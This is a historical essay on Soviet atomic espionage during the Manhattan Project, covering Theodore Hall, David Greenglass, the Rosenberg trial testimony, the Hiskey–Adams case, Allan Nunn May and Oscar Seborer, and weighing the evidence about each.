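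They met at Kurnakov's home on October 23 and talked about politics and education for nearly an hour. When Hall began biting his nails, Kurnakov asked what was worrying him. Hall described the bomb and produced a neatly written report, which he said any physicist would understand.

Kurnakov thought this might be a trap. But Hall had hoped to find a third person there, and Kurnakov reasoned that someone setting a trap would have kept the report until a Soviet official turned up. Kurnakov's wife pretended to go shopping so she could check the street. She then took the report out of the house while he walked around outside to draw away anyone watching.

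When several days passed without an introduction, Hall sent Sax to the consulate with a copy. Sax could ask for a vice consul by name because his mother had met the man at a reception for a Russian relief charity. Anatoli Yakovlev, the officer who also handled Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold, received him. Moscow approved the connection in November, took Kurnakov off the case and gave Hall and Sax the code names Mlad ("young") and Star ("old").

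The offer came at a good time for the NKGB. According to a plan its intelligence chief approved on November 5, its New York station had recruited only one source on the bomb since the work began, a man with poor access who did not know whom he was helping. The station had also lost touch with Fuchs, and Gold did not learn until mid-November, from Fuchs's sister, that Fuchs was in New Mexico.

### What he delivered

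The wartime records describe three deliveries. The October 1944 report covered Los Alamos and the scientists there, with a list of physicists on its last page. In conversation, Hall added the locations of the other main sites and described the bomb as "a kind of cannon within a bomb," which is the gun-type design. He said the bomb's structure was not his division but he could find out about it. Kurnakov's account does not support The Nation's claim that Hall set out to give away the implosion work, though Kurnakov was not a physicist, wrote partly from memory, and may have missed something.

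The second delivery came in the spring of 1945. Hall wrote to Sax in March to ask for a meeting, and Sax took a bus to New Mexico, probably to Albuquerque. Officials questioned him when he got off. He told them he was visiting the university, then stayed three days and attended lectures. Sax copied Hall's notes onto a newspaper in milk, which serves as invisible ink, and burned the originals. Yakovlev struggled to develop the copy and could not read some of the words.

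The KGB's New York station summarized part of this material in a cable of May 26, which appears in the Wilson Center's *New York KGB Station – Moscow Center Cables, 1945* (2010). The cable lists eight places where work on the bomb was under way, including Hanford, Chicago, Montreal, Los Alamos and a test site in New Mexico, and names the directors of most of them. It also mentions a short description of four ways to produce uranium-235.

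The list wrongly places production by diffusion in New Jersey and by the electromagnetic method at Berkeley, when both plants were at Oak Ridge. Sax may have made the mistakes when he copied the notes, or Yakovlev when he deciphered them. Hall may also have had only a rough knowledge of the other sites, which would suggest that Groves's limits on contact between sites had some effect.

The cable contains nothing about implosion, but the New York station had not finished processing the material. In June the station told Moscow that the material as a whole was very valuable.

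The New York station replaced Sax for the third delivery. Los Alamos security officers probably already had him on file as someone who wrote to Hall, and he would have had trouble explaining a second visit to the university. The new courier, code-named Leslie, was evidently Lona Cohen, who had a doctor's note recommending a long vacation. The station sent her west in July without first telling her why. Hall could not make the meeting and moved it to August 18, after the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A week after that date, the station was still waiting for her.

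Vassiliev does not record what Cohen brought back. An NKGB report from that August lists the subjects Hall covered as the construction of the bomb, the course of the research and the dates for the first models. This is fairly good evidence that he reported on design. The more specific claim that he filled important gaps in Fuchs's account of implosion comes from Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's book *Bombshell* (1997).

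Hall also came close to exposing himself. Early in 1945 his roommate, the physicist Roy Glauber, complained that the Allies were keeping the bomb secret from the Soviet Union and said he would tell the Russians if he could. Hall hinted that he had already done something like that. Glauber got scared, took back what he had said and moved out two weeks later. This account comes from Sax, who did not give it to his Soviet contacts until June. Glauber did not report Hall, but Moscow blamed Yakovlev for failing to train his agents and told New York to treat Hall as compromised. That order appears in both Vassiliev's notes and a Wilson Center transcript of a decrypted cable.

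### Why a second source mattered

Hall's information overlapped with material Moscow already had. In April 1945, before Sax's trip, Moscow told its New York station that a report from Fuchs on the explosive method and electromagnetic separation was of great value.

Even so, a second report was useful, because one spy can be mistaken, and a counterintelligence service can feed him false information. Beria had suspected such a trick from the start. Fuchs and Hall had come to Soviet intelligence in different countries, about three years apart, and neither knew about the other. To deceive Moscow through both, the Americans would have had to control two men and keep their stories consistent.

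The NKGB was already checking sources against each other. After a stranger left a secret document on the project at the consulate, Moscow told New York in August 1944 that other sources corroborated the document and ordered a search for the stranger. Soviet scientists later made the technical comparisons.

The two men also did different work, Fuchs as a theorist and Hall as an experimenter. Hall told Kurnakov that everyone knew the principle of the bomb and that the results of practical tests mattered most. A designer working from Fuchs's calculations would want to know whether the tests agreed with them. Hall's information could only partly check Fuchs's, though, because both men relied on the same laboratory. If Los Alamos had measured something wrong, both could have passed on the error in good faith.

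Having two sources also helped the Soviets when they couldn't reach one of them. Hall's spring delivery came between Fuchs's meetings with Gold in February and June 1945.

### Questioned in Chicago

The cable New York sent on November 11, 1944, gave Hall's and Sax's real names because Moscow had not yet assigned them code names. American codebreakers read it in 1949 or early 1950. Unlike with Gold, the FBI therefore did not have to work out who Hall was.

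By then Hall was a graduate student at the University of Chicago. The Army had withdrawn his clearance in June 1946, after finding left-wing publications he had received by mail and a joking letter about the bomb from his sister-in-law, but it did not suspect him of spying. The FBI opened its investigation in April 1950. In March 1951 agents questioned Hall and Sax separately for three hours. Hall said he had never given information to anyone not entitled to it, and neither man confessed.

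According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, the government did not prosecute Hall because it had too little evidence apart from the cables and considered the codebreaking too valuable to reveal in open court. Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, also thought a court would reject the cables as hearsay. Fuchs's confession had made the cables unnecessary in his case. Gold could testify about Fuchs and Greenglass, but he had not been Hall's courier.

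The Nation finds this explanation unconvincing because William Weisband, a Soviet spy at the codebreaking center, had already told Moscow about the work. The historian Peter Kuznick adds that prosecutors could have indicted Hall's wife to pressure him, as they did with Ethel Rosenberg, or charged him with lying to the FBI.

Weisband's betrayal weakens the case for secrecy, but it would not have made the cables admissible or produced a witness. Hall married in 1947, so prosecutors could hardly have accused his wife of helping with the wartime deliveries. Convicting him of lying about espionage would have required much the same evidence as convicting him of espionage.

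### His brother's missiles

Dave Lindorff, who wrote The Nation's article, thinks the Air Force protected Hall for the sake of his brother Edward, an Air Force major who designed rocket engines for missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Arresting Theodore as a spy would probably have ended Edward's career, whatever the Air Force thought of Edward's own loyalty.

Lindorff's evidence is Edward's FBI file. In January 1951 J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, warned General Joseph Carroll, the head of the Air Force's investigative office, about the brothers. In March Hoover asked to have Edward interviewed, which happened eleven weeks later with one of Carroll's officers in the room. By August the Air Force had promoted Edward to lieutenant colonel, and the following February the FBI ended its close surveillance of Theodore and Sax. Carroll's son told Lindorff that his father would have been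 willing to stand up to Hoover.

The file contains no Air Force request to leave Theodore alone. The Air Force says it has no file on Edward and that any records may have been destroyed, so someone could still have made such a request. But the FBI had questioned Theodore before it asked to see Edward, and it then tried to use Edward to put pressure on him. Agents warned Edward that Theodore's refusal to cooperate could affect Edward's own career, and Edward promised to go to Chicago and talk to him. The trip achieved nothing, which could also explain why the FBI gave up.

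Edward left the Air Force in 1959, and the government still did not charge Hall. When FBI agents questioned Glauber in 1966, he denied knowing of any spying. Edward's work may have made officials less eager to pursue Hall, but the lack of usable evidence is enough to explain why Hall was never charged.

Edward may have helped Theodore in a more ordinary way. Theodore's widow, Joan, recalled that Edward drove overnight to Chicago after the March questioning, signaled that the phone was probably bugged and took his brother outside to talk. But Edward told the FBI in June that he had last visited a year earlier.

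### His reasons, in 1944 and in the 1990s

In July 1995 the US government released its first 49 translations of Venona cables, which Robert L. Benson says were all about atomic espionage. Hall was living in Cambridge, England, where he had worked as a biophysicist. Former KGB officers had earlier published stories about a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus," but the details did not fit Hall. The CIA's *Project SOLO and Seborers* concludes that Soviet or Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall.

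In a written statement published in 1997, Hall said he had thought an American monopoly on the bomb was dangerous and had planned only "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent," to tell the Soviets that the project existed. He was more direct in a 1998 television interview, saying he had decided to give the Russians atomic secrets because a monopoly could turn one country into a menace, as Nazi Germany had been.

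Kurnakov had asked Hall for his reasons at their first meeting. Hall answered that the Soviet Union was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing." He added that since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, the Soviet Union should know about it and keep up with its progress, so that nobody could blackmail the Soviets at a peace conference.

Both versions of Hall's account include the fear of what one side could do with the bomb. But in 1944 he trusted the Soviet Union more than the other powers, and he seems to have settled for a balance because a Soviet monopoly was impossible. By the 1990s he no longer mentioned that trust in his account.

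Kurnakov may have made Hall sound more pro-Soviet to please Moscow, and Hall may have said what he thought a Soviet sympathizer wanted to hear. But Kurnakov also reported Hall's doubts about communism, including his worry that people would lose the will to strive once it had made life good for everyone.

The claim about a brief encounter is harder to believe. At that first meeting Hall offered to arrange further meetings and report on the experiments, and the following March he asked for the next meeting himself.

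His argument for a balance does not depend entirely on his motives. A country that alone has the bomb can threaten others without fear of retaliation, until a second country has it too. Lindorff thinks events proved Hall right. He cites American plans from the late 1940s for a preemptive attack on the Soviet Union, using hundreds of bombs the United States expected to have by 1951, and points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

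Military staffs also plan for wars their governments do not intend to start, so the plans alone do not show that an attack was likely. The United States did not use the bomb against the Soviet Union during its four years of monopoly, though its arsenal was small for much of that time. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually without Hall, so his argument depends on how dangerous the extra years of American monopoly would have been, which nobody can know. Lindorff concedes that Hall was wrong to expect a nuclear standoff to lead to a ban on the weapons, since it led to an arms race instead.

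Other scientists shared Hall's worry but did not spy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to share information with the Soviet Union, and the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat quit the project. Hall talked it over with Sax, who was about a year older, and decided for himself to spy.

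## David Greenglass, the machinist recruited through his family

David Greenglass was an Army machinist who made equipment for the implosion experiments at Los Alamos. Fuchs and Hall volunteered to spy, but Greenglass did it because his wife, Ruth, and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, asked him to. He understood much less of what he saw than the two physicists did, and his information was less valuable to the Soviet Union. But he learned a good deal that his job did not require him to know, and Soviet intelligence made a mistake in handling him that later led the FBI from Fuchs to the Rosenbergs.

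The main source on Greenglass's spying is his testimony at the Rosenbergs' trial in March 1951, much of which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted. He had pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution, and he later admitted lying about his sister, Ethel Rosenberg. His account of the machine shop is more reliable, because a scientist who used the shop confirmed much of it.

### From New York to the Los Alamos shop

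Greenglass was born in 1922 and grew up on New York's Lower East Side. He joined the Young Communist League at 16, trained as a machinist and entered the Army in April 1943. He spent a year at various posts before the Army sent him to Oak Ridge in July 1944. He was there for about two weeks and heard lectures on secrecy and the Espionage Act, but nobody told him what the project was for. In August he took a train to Los Alamos.

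Greenglass had hidden or disguised his Communist ties to get his clearance, and friends had written him glowing references. The Joint Committee's staff explain that the Army could not concentrate on screening the few employees who would learn the most, because it was trying to keep every employee from alerting Germany or Japan. They estimate that about 200,000 people worked on the project in the three countries and only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union vital information. They count Greenglass among those few hundred, although his job description would not have suggested it.

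### What he could learn in a machine shop

Greenglass worked in the smallest of three machine shops in the technical area. It served the high-explosives group under George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist. Scientists who needed apparatus could order it through the procurement office or bring in a sketch and explain it to one of the machinists.

Walter Koski, a physical chemist who studied implosion, used the shop to make molds for explosive lenses. He gave the men in charge rough sketches and explained whatever else they needed to know. After each round of tests, he brought a revised design. Koski testified that he had never personally handed Greenglass a sketch, but that Greenglass was in a position to see the sketches.

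Compartmentalization could not have kept these drawings from the machinists, who needed them to do their work. Greenglass's superiors had told him he was to know only what his job required, but for lens molds, that was enough to be useful to a foreign government. He later became assistant foreman and then, for about his last two months, foreman.

Greenglass also learned things through casual talk. The physicist Niels Bohr worked at Los Alamos under the name Baker, and Greenglass knew him only by that name until a colleague mentioned in passing who he was. The laboratory's security handbook already instructed employees to protect secrets they learned by accident as carefully as those they needed for their work.

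From early 1945 Greenglass also went looking for information. He could visit other parts of the laboratory and had friends in several of them. When a conversation turned to something he did not know, he listened closely and asked questions, taking care not to show why he was interested. He did not need to break into anything or attend the scientists' Colloquium to obtain information that the Joint Committee's staff concluded was "far beyond the scope of his assigned duties."

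### Recruitment by his wife and brother-in-law

Greenglass was about 15 when he got to know Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who married Ethel in 1939. He testified that Julius and Ethel had praised Soviet socialism at his mother's home two or three times a week. He also told the court that he had worshiped Julius as a hero, and that even after he began to have doubts, he kept spying because he did not want to let Julius down.

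By 1944 Julius was collecting military secrets for the NKGB from a group of friends. The Joint Committee's staff knew of no link between this group and the bomb except Greenglass. Julius had recommended Ruth to Soviet intelligence because her apartment could be used to photograph documents. Soviet intelligence took an interest in her and then realized that her husband was working on the Manhattan Project. In September Julius's Soviet contact, Alexander Feklisov, reported to Moscow that the couple were intelligent, capable and devoted to the cause.

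Ruth visited David in Albuquerque at the end of November, around their second wedding anniversary. On a walk outside the city, she told him that Julius had said David was working on an atomic bomb and wanted information for the Soviet Union. David testified that this was how he learned the purpose of Los Alamos. If so, the Army had kept it from him for more than three months, until he learned it through a Soviet spy ring.

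Greenglass testified that Julius had argued that the Soviet Union was an ally and was not getting information it deserved. He said he was frightened and refused, then changed his mind overnight. But he had already written to Ruth that he would be glad to join the "community project" that Julius and his friends had in mind. The letter reads like an answer to an invitation, so he may have agreed before she arrived.

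Greenglass described the site to Ruth, estimated how many people worked in the technical area, and gave her the names of Oppenheimer, Bohr and Kistiakowsky. She memorized it all because Julius had told her not to write anything down.

In January 1945 Greenglass went home to New York on leave, and Julius asked him to write down everything he knew. To help him recognize useful information, Julius described the gun-type bomb, although Greenglass's shop was working on implosion. This was the first description of an atomic bomb Greenglass had heard. Julius had no job on the project and presumably got the description from his Soviet contact.

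Greenglass gave Julius several sketches of lens molds, a list of scientists, and the names of people at Los Alamos who seemed sympathetic to communism and might help. A few nights later, Julius introduced him to a Russian, who got into his car and questioned him about lenses while they drove around Manhattan. The man asked for the mathematical formula for the curve of a lens, the explosive used, and how it was set off, but Greenglass could not answer.

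### Harry Gold in Albuquerque

Ruth planned to move to Albuquerque, and the Rosenbergs invited her and David to dinner to arrange how a courier would reach them there. They introduced a friend, Ann Sidorovich, as the likely courier. The group considered having the two women exchange purses in a Denver movie theater but settled on a meeting outside a Safeway store in Albuquerque. In case someone else came, Julius gave Ruth one piece of the side of a Jell-O box and kept the matching piece.

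Sidorovich never came. On a Sunday morning in June, Harry Gold knocked at the Greenglasses' apartment and said, "Julius sent me." Greenglass took his piece of the box from Ruth's wallet, and it fitted the one Gold had brought. In court, Greenglass initially said the visit was on the first Sunday of the month, but later said it was on the third Sunday.

Greenglass had nothing ready, so he asked Gold to return that afternoon. He began to describe a man he thought might make a good recruit, but Gold cut him off. Greenglass spent the next few hours drawing a lens mold and one of Koski's experiments and writing explanations on separate sheets. He added another list of possible recruits. Gold gave him $500 and, after hearing that Ruth had recently had a miscarriage, promised to see about more money.

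The report also mentioned the coming test in the New Mexico desert, one of the project's most closely held plans, more than a month before it took place. Greenglass had learned of it through shop talk and mistakenly believed that the laboratory was going to set off ordinary explosives equal in force to an atomic bomb.

### The sketch of the bomb

Greenglass came home on leave again in September 1945, after the war ended. Julius woke him on his first morning back and asked what he had brought. Greenglass said he had a pretty good description of the bomb itself. Ruth did not want him to hand it over, but he told her he had gone this far and would do the rest.

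Greenglass testified that he wrote about 12 pages that day. They included a cross-section of the implosion bomb, an explanation of its parts, and more names of scientists and possible recruits. He had worked on some of the equipment himself and pieced together the rest from conversations. Julius paid him $200 and, according to Greenglass, burned the handwritten pages in a frying pan once there was a typed copy.

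Julius wanted Greenglass to stay at Los Alamos as a civilian and keep reporting, but Greenglass preferred to go home, and the Army discharged him in February 1946. Julius then suggested that he study nuclear physics at a university where he could renew his Los Alamos friendships, with Soviet money to supplement his veterans' benefits. Greenglass said he would try but never enrolled. The two men ran a machine shop together until 1949.

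### What his material was worth

The prosecution used Koski to show that the lens sketches mattered. He testified that they were reasonably accurate, that nobody had published anything on the subject, and that an expert could have learned from them what Los Alamos was doing. Under cross-examination he agreed that the sketches were rough and left out the dimensions, and said that making a lens mold was precision work. When the prosecutor questioned him again, he maintained that the design was the important thing and that the sketches showed how the parts related to one another.

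Koski testified about the lens molds and the experiment, but not about the September drawing of the whole bomb. The jury saw only copies that Greenglass had drawn from memory in 1950 and 1951, and nobody in the courtroom could compare them with the pages that had gone to Moscow.

Emanuel Bloch, Julius's lawyer, asked the judge to keep the drawing of the bomb secret. He probably hoped to show that his client cared about national security, but the request made the drawing look more important. The judge sent the public out but let reporters stay while Greenglass explained the drawing, and the New York Times printed an account of his testimony. The court record stayed sealed until 1966. Many scientists who then examined the material called it worthless.

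Their judgment does not necessarily contradict Koski's. Koski was mainly addressing whether a foreign expert could tell from the lens sketches what the laboratory was working on. A rough sketch would be enough for that, but to build a bomb the expert would also need measurements and test results, and Greenglass could not supply much of either.

The Joint Committee's staff reached a similar conclusion in 1951, weeks after the trial. They ranked Greenglass as the least effective of the four spies they studied, though they thought his bomb drawing had "a theatrical quality" and might at first seem the most damaging thing any of the spies had done. The other three were Fuchs and two physicists from the Canadian part of the project, Bruno Pontecorvo and Allan Nunn May. The staff had no proof that Pontecorvo had passed on secrets during the war, so his place in the ranking was partly a guess.

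The staff also had some evidence of what Soviet intelligence thought of Greenglass. After Gold's June trip, his Soviet superior told him to go back to New Mexico to see Fuchs. When Gold offered to visit Greenglass again too, the superior said it was not worth the trouble. The proposal that Greenglass go to college suggests that his handlers wanted him to understand more of what he saw.

The argument for giving Greenglass more credit is that he could add to Fuchs's reports. The staff thought he could confirm some of what Fuchs said and might have known practical details about making lens molds that a theorist would not. Greenglass also gave Julius his first lens sketches about a month before Fuchs told Gold why Los Alamos had turned to implosion. The sketches may have been among the first hints of the method to reach Moscow, although they would have been hard to interpret on their own. But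 Hall, a trained physicist, was better able than Greenglass to check Fuchs's account.

### One courier for two sources

Gold's superiors sent him to both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip to avoid the trouble and risk of sending a second courier. But this meant that anyone who caught Gold could find both sources. Gold's greeting at Greenglass's apartment door also included the first name of the man who had recruited Greenglass.

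Greenglass testified that Julius came to see him in February 1950, a few days after the news of Fuchs's arrest, and took him for a walk. Julius said that the man who had visited Albuquerque had also been Fuchs's contact, that the FBI would probably arrest the man soon, and that he would lead them to Greenglass. Julius told Greenglass to leave the country.

At first, the FBI knew little about Fuchs's courier. Robert Lamphere, the agent in charge of the search, knew that the man had some background in chemistry, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he recalled that New York City had at least 50,000 chemists. An FBI agent visited Greenglass that February and asked whom he had known at Los Alamos. They talked for about an hour over coffee, and the agent left without learning anything about the spying.

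Gold confessed in May and implicated Greenglass. By then Julius had worked out an escape route through Mexico and Europe to Czechoslovakia, and he gave Greenglass $5,000 in two payments. Greenglass had passport photographs taken but decided to stay. He spent the first $1,000 on household bills, and the other $4,000 paid for his lawyer. FBI agents took him in on June 15 after searching his apartment, and he soon named Julius.

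### The trial and the testimony against Ethel

On March 29, 1951, a jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg of conspiracy to commit espionage, and the government executed them in 1953. Greenglass received a 15-year sentence and served nine and a half years. Prosecutors named Ruth as a co-conspirator but never charged her.

Greenglass's most damaging testimony against his sister Ethel was that she had typed his notes on the bomb in September 1945. He also said that she had helped persuade Ruth to recruit him. But in August 1950 he had told a grand jury, "I never spoke to my sister about this at all." A court released that transcript in 2015 after a lawsuit by historians and the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The Archive's *New Rosenberg Grand Jury Testimony Released!* (2015) points out that his grand jury testimony does not mention Ethel typing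 anything.

Ruth's grand jury testimony, which the National Security Archive (2008) had helped release earlier, also conflicts with the trial testimony. She said she had written out her husband's information by hand. According to FBI records cited in History News Network's *Secret Testimony Released from the Rosenberg Atomic Espionage Case*, the couple first mentioned Ethel's typing ten days before the trial. Decades later, Greenglass told the journalist Sam Roberts that he had lied to protect his wife. He thought Ruth had probably done the typing but said he could not remember.

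David Vladeck, the lawyer who led the suit for the records, said prosecutors had charged Ethel to pressure Julius into confessing. Neither confessed. Brad Snyder, a legal scholar, thought the contrast between the two sets of testimony would have been grounds to overturn her conviction.

The case against Julius does not depend on who typed the notes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Testimony released from Rosenberg brother in famous spy case* reports that historians and lawyers found support in the 2015 transcript for two long-opposed views, that prosecutors framed Ethel and that Julius played a central part in a spy ring. Tom Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, concluded that Ethel knew about the spying but was not an active spy. Lamphere, who helped break the case, opposed her execution.

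## Spies caught during the war and spies found decades later

No American official suspected Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass of spying during the war. These three best-known cases give a misleading picture of Soviet spying on the project. During the war, investigators found Soviet contacts at Berkeley and Chicago and removed the people involved from secret work. Soon after the war ended, a Soviet defector exposed a British physicist in Montreal. The public did not learn for more than 60 years that two American soldiers, Oscar Seborer and George Koval, had also spied.

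### The Berkeley contacts

According to the Department of Energy, investigators learned in February 1943 that the Soviets were trying to reach physicists at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory. They put the scientists under surveillance and, where possible, had them drafted so that the Army could assign them to other work. The Army could draft a man without proving anything against him or telling him what it suspected.

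The main contact was Steve Nelson, the Communist Party's organizer in the county that includes Berkeley. In August 1943 an informant told Army agents that Nelson would be at Joseph Weinberg's home that evening. Weinberg was a young physicist on the project. James Murray, who led the agents, later testified about the evening to the House Un-American Activities Committee, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted his testimony. He and two others watched from the roof next door as Nelson, Weinberg and at least five more people, some of them from the laboratory, sat around a dining table. When Nelson got up to help Weinberg with a stuck window, Murray saw his face clearly. After Nelson left, Murray bumped into him on the street to get a closer look.

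Murray thought the conversation looked serious, but his published testimony does not show what it was about. The House committee accused Weinberg of giving atomic material to Communist couriers. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) says that officials had excluded him from the project before he learned any secrets. But a witness told the committee that Weinberg was already doing project work in January 1943, so he probably knew some. The published evidence does not settle whether he passed any on.

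Weinberg told the committee that he did not recall meeting Nelson. The committee recommended charging him with perjury, which would be easier to prove than espionage because prosecutors would need to show only that the two men knew each other. Colonel John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, confirmed that Nelson had contacted Weinberg, but an executive order barred him from telling the committee more. In April 1951 a grand jury was still considering the perjury charge. Nelson and two of the Berkeley physicists were under indictment for contempt of Congress because they had refused to answer questions, but none of the three was charged with spying.

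The laboratory also dismissed a scientist, probably Martin Kamen, for his contacts with Soviet officials. Sources disagree on whether this happened in 1944 or 1945. The Department of Energy says that investigators caught the scientist passing information, while Klehr and Haynes know of no evidence that Kamen took large amounts of it.

Some people in the Berkeley party circle reached Los Alamos despite the surveillance. Robert Davis, who had joined the party while at the Radiation Laboratory, moved there in March 1943 after burning his and his wife's membership cards. David Hawkins, later an author of Los Alamos's official history, arrived in May, shortly after leaving the party. The Joint Committee's staff do not accuse either man of spying.

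### Clarence Hiskey and Arthur Adams

Investigators found a more serious leak in Chicago. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist, worked on the project at Columbia University and, from October 1943, at the Metallurgical Laboratory. The project hired him even though a former teacher had told the FBI in 1941 that he was a brilliant chemist and a Communist, and his old professors had told Army investigators that he was "an out-and-out Red." His superior at Columbia, the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, warned him at least once to stop discussing his work with people not authorized to hear about it.

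In March 1942 Hiskey told an old college friend, Zalmond Franklin, that he was working on a powerful radioactive bomb. Franklin was a courier for Soviet state security, and his report led Moscow to try to recruit Hiskey. The effort failed because Hiskey already worked for the rival service, the GRU.

Hiskey's GRU controller was Arthur Adams, who had entered the United States from Canada in 1938 under a false Canadian identity. He was nominally the treasurer of a company that seems never to have done any business. Because he had no diplomatic post, he was not among the Soviet officials the FBI routinely watched, and the FBI did not know about him before 1944.

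That year, after another tip that Hiskey was a Communist, Army agents followed him and saw him with a man they later identified as Adams. Investigators broke into Adams's New York hotel room and found books on atomic theory and notes suggesting that he knew about the project. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army could remove him by calling him to active duty. It sent him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle.

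The day after he got his orders, Hiskey met Adams in Chicago. He then flew to Cleveland and arranged for another project chemist, John Chapin, to meet Adams later. On the plane, Hiskey told the passenger next to him, an undercover Army investigator, that capitalism had to go. During Hiskey's journey to Canada, another investigator searched his luggage and found seven pages of notes that amounted to an outline of the whole project. The Army quietly took the luggage, and Hiskey never reported it missing.

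The Army believed it could court-martial Hiskey for keeping the notes, but it left him in Canada to avoid drawing attention to the project. It turned the Adams case over to the FBI in August 1944. A letter from Adams had already reached Moscow in June, with about 1,000 pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the head of the GRU passed another 3,869 pages from Adams to an official overseeing the Soviet bomb. Even after the FBI began watching him, Adams got a heavy suitcase into a car belonging to the GRU's chief in the United States.

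Hiskey may not have supplied all of this. Hotel records show that Adams stayed in Chicago at least eight times before Hiskey moved there, so he may have had another source at the laboratory. The June letter also contained mistakes, including a reference to a plutonium plant in Mississippi. Neither the Army nor the FBI ever determined how much Hiskey had given away.

The Army wanted to keep Adams in the country but avoid a public espionage case. The FBI prepared minor charges, mainly over his immigration papers, to use only if he tried to leave. In February 1945 he evaded agents in New York. They soon found him on a train and followed him to Portland, Oregon, where he realized they were watching him and bought a ticket back. He disappeared for good on January 23, 1946, the day the FBI received approval to interview him.

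The Justice Department considered charges several times after that, but most of its evidence was unusable or weak:

- The most damaging physical evidence came from illegal searches, so prosecutors could not use it in court.
- No agent had seen Hiskey or Chapin give Adams any papers, and the FBI had never seen Hiskey and Adams together, because the Army had done that part of the surveillance.
- Chapin admitted in 1946 that both men had asked him to spy, but he had earlier denied it, and he said that he had refused.
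- Hiskey invoked his right not to incriminate himself. He stood trial only for contempt of Congress and won an acquittal.

The Army's wartime priorities made some sense. Removing Hiskey cut off his access at once, whereas a trial might have revealed the bomb project to Germany and Japan. But because the Army was cautious, Adams stayed in the United States for another year and a half, during which he delivered more material.

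### Allan Nunn May and the defector in Ottawa

Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had become a Communist before the war, joined the British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal in January 1943. He visited the Metallurgical Laboratory three times, meeting General Groves on one visit, and learned about problems that engineers had overcome in building the plutonium reactors at Hanford. He also knew some facts about Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, although he worked at neither.

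According to the Department of Energy, May made his first delivery in February 1945. He later confessed to writing a general report on what he knew about atomic energy. Shortly before the war ended, he also gave laboratory samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, both of which can sustain a chain reaction, to a Soviet military officer in Montreal.

Newspapers focused mostly on the samples, but the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were sure that May's information helped the Soviet Union much more. They were probably right. Soviet scientists could make measurements on a small sample, but they could not learn from it how to produce more. May also knew about reactors, whereas Fuchs's knowledge of production was mostly about uranium-235.

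The authorities learned about May because Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in 1945 with papers that exposed a large GRU spy ring in Canada. May was the only member who had supplied atomic secrets. He was teaching physics in London when he was arrested in early 1946. Unlike Hiskey, he confessed, and he was sentenced to ten years in prison.

Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist on the same Canadian project, is a less certain case. He fled to the Soviet Union with his family in 1950. The Department of Energy lists him as a wartime spy, but he denied it. The Joint Committee's staff grouped him with the spies anyway, because they assumed Moscow would learn everything he remembered.

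### Oscar Seborer, the fourth spy at Los Alamos

Oscar Seborer came from a family of Polish Jewish immigrants in New York, and he and his siblings were all drawn to the Communist Party. He was studying electrical engineering when he joined the Army in 1942. The Army sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. After the war he worked on Navy electronics. Navy security officers came to distrust him because of his Communist associations, but they did not suspect him of spying. He resigned in June 1951 and sailed for Europe the next month with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother. They settled in East Germany and later moved to Moscow, where they lived under the name Smith.

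The FBI learned about Seborer's spying through Jack Childs, an informant it was using for something else. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reconstructs the case from FBI files. Childs carried messages and money between the American Communist Party and its foreign allies. In late 1954 he noticed that Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for the Soviet trading company Amtorg, was trying to trace the Seborers through Canadian Communists.

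Childs kept asking why, and in November 1955 Needleman wrote down the names of the four travelers and added next to Oscar's, "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb." Then he burned the paper. An FBI microphone in his office had picked up an earlier conversation in which he hinted at Oscar's work in New Mexico.

The FBI could not investigate openly without making Needleman suspicious of Childs, so it persuaded a worried relative of the Seborers to write to the family and used her letter as an excuse for a few interviews. By then the FBI could no longer reach Oscar.

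The story stayed hidden in a few dozen of the tens of thousands of pages that the FBI released in 2011. Klehr and Haynes connected those pages with Vassiliev's notes from the KGB files, which mention a Los Alamos source called GODSEND. He was one of three brothers in a group that someone at Amtorg organized. In 1947 Moscow asked its officers to find out whether GODSEND could return to Los Alamos, and Seborer applied for a job there that May. No document gives GODSEND's real name, but the evidence that he was Seborer is convincing.

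### How much Seborer could have given away

The evidence about the value of Seborer's information conflicts. Needleman said Oscar had been the "main man in the operation," and the brothers expected to face execution if they went home. But Needleman was pressing Childs for help at the time, so he had reason to make the matter sound important. The Soviet government gave Oscar a medal in 1964, but the KGB wrote in 1947 that it had hardly used the group. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the GRU may have run the group before 1945, perhaps through Arthur Adams, whom Needleman knew. That would explain why the KGB got so little from the group, but their suggestion is a guess based on who knew whom.

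Newspapers made much stronger claims. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), following the New York Times, reported that Seborer had passed on sensitive information about the bomb's design. In January 2020, after Los Alamos declassified some papers about Seborer, the New York Times claimed that he had probably known more than the other three spies there and had played a crucial role in how quickly the Soviets copied the bomb. Klehr says in RallyPoint's copy of that story, *Fourth Spy at Los Alamos Knew a Bomb's Inner Secrets*, that the new information made him think something he had taken for exaggeration might be true.

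Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, rejected the newspaper's claim. In *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), he used the same papers to work out what Seborer's job would have let him see. Seborer's group developed the circuit that set off all the implosion bomb's detonators at once. Seborer also helped prepare measurements for the Trinity test, whose director called him "extremely valuable." After the war he moved to a division that assembled weapons.

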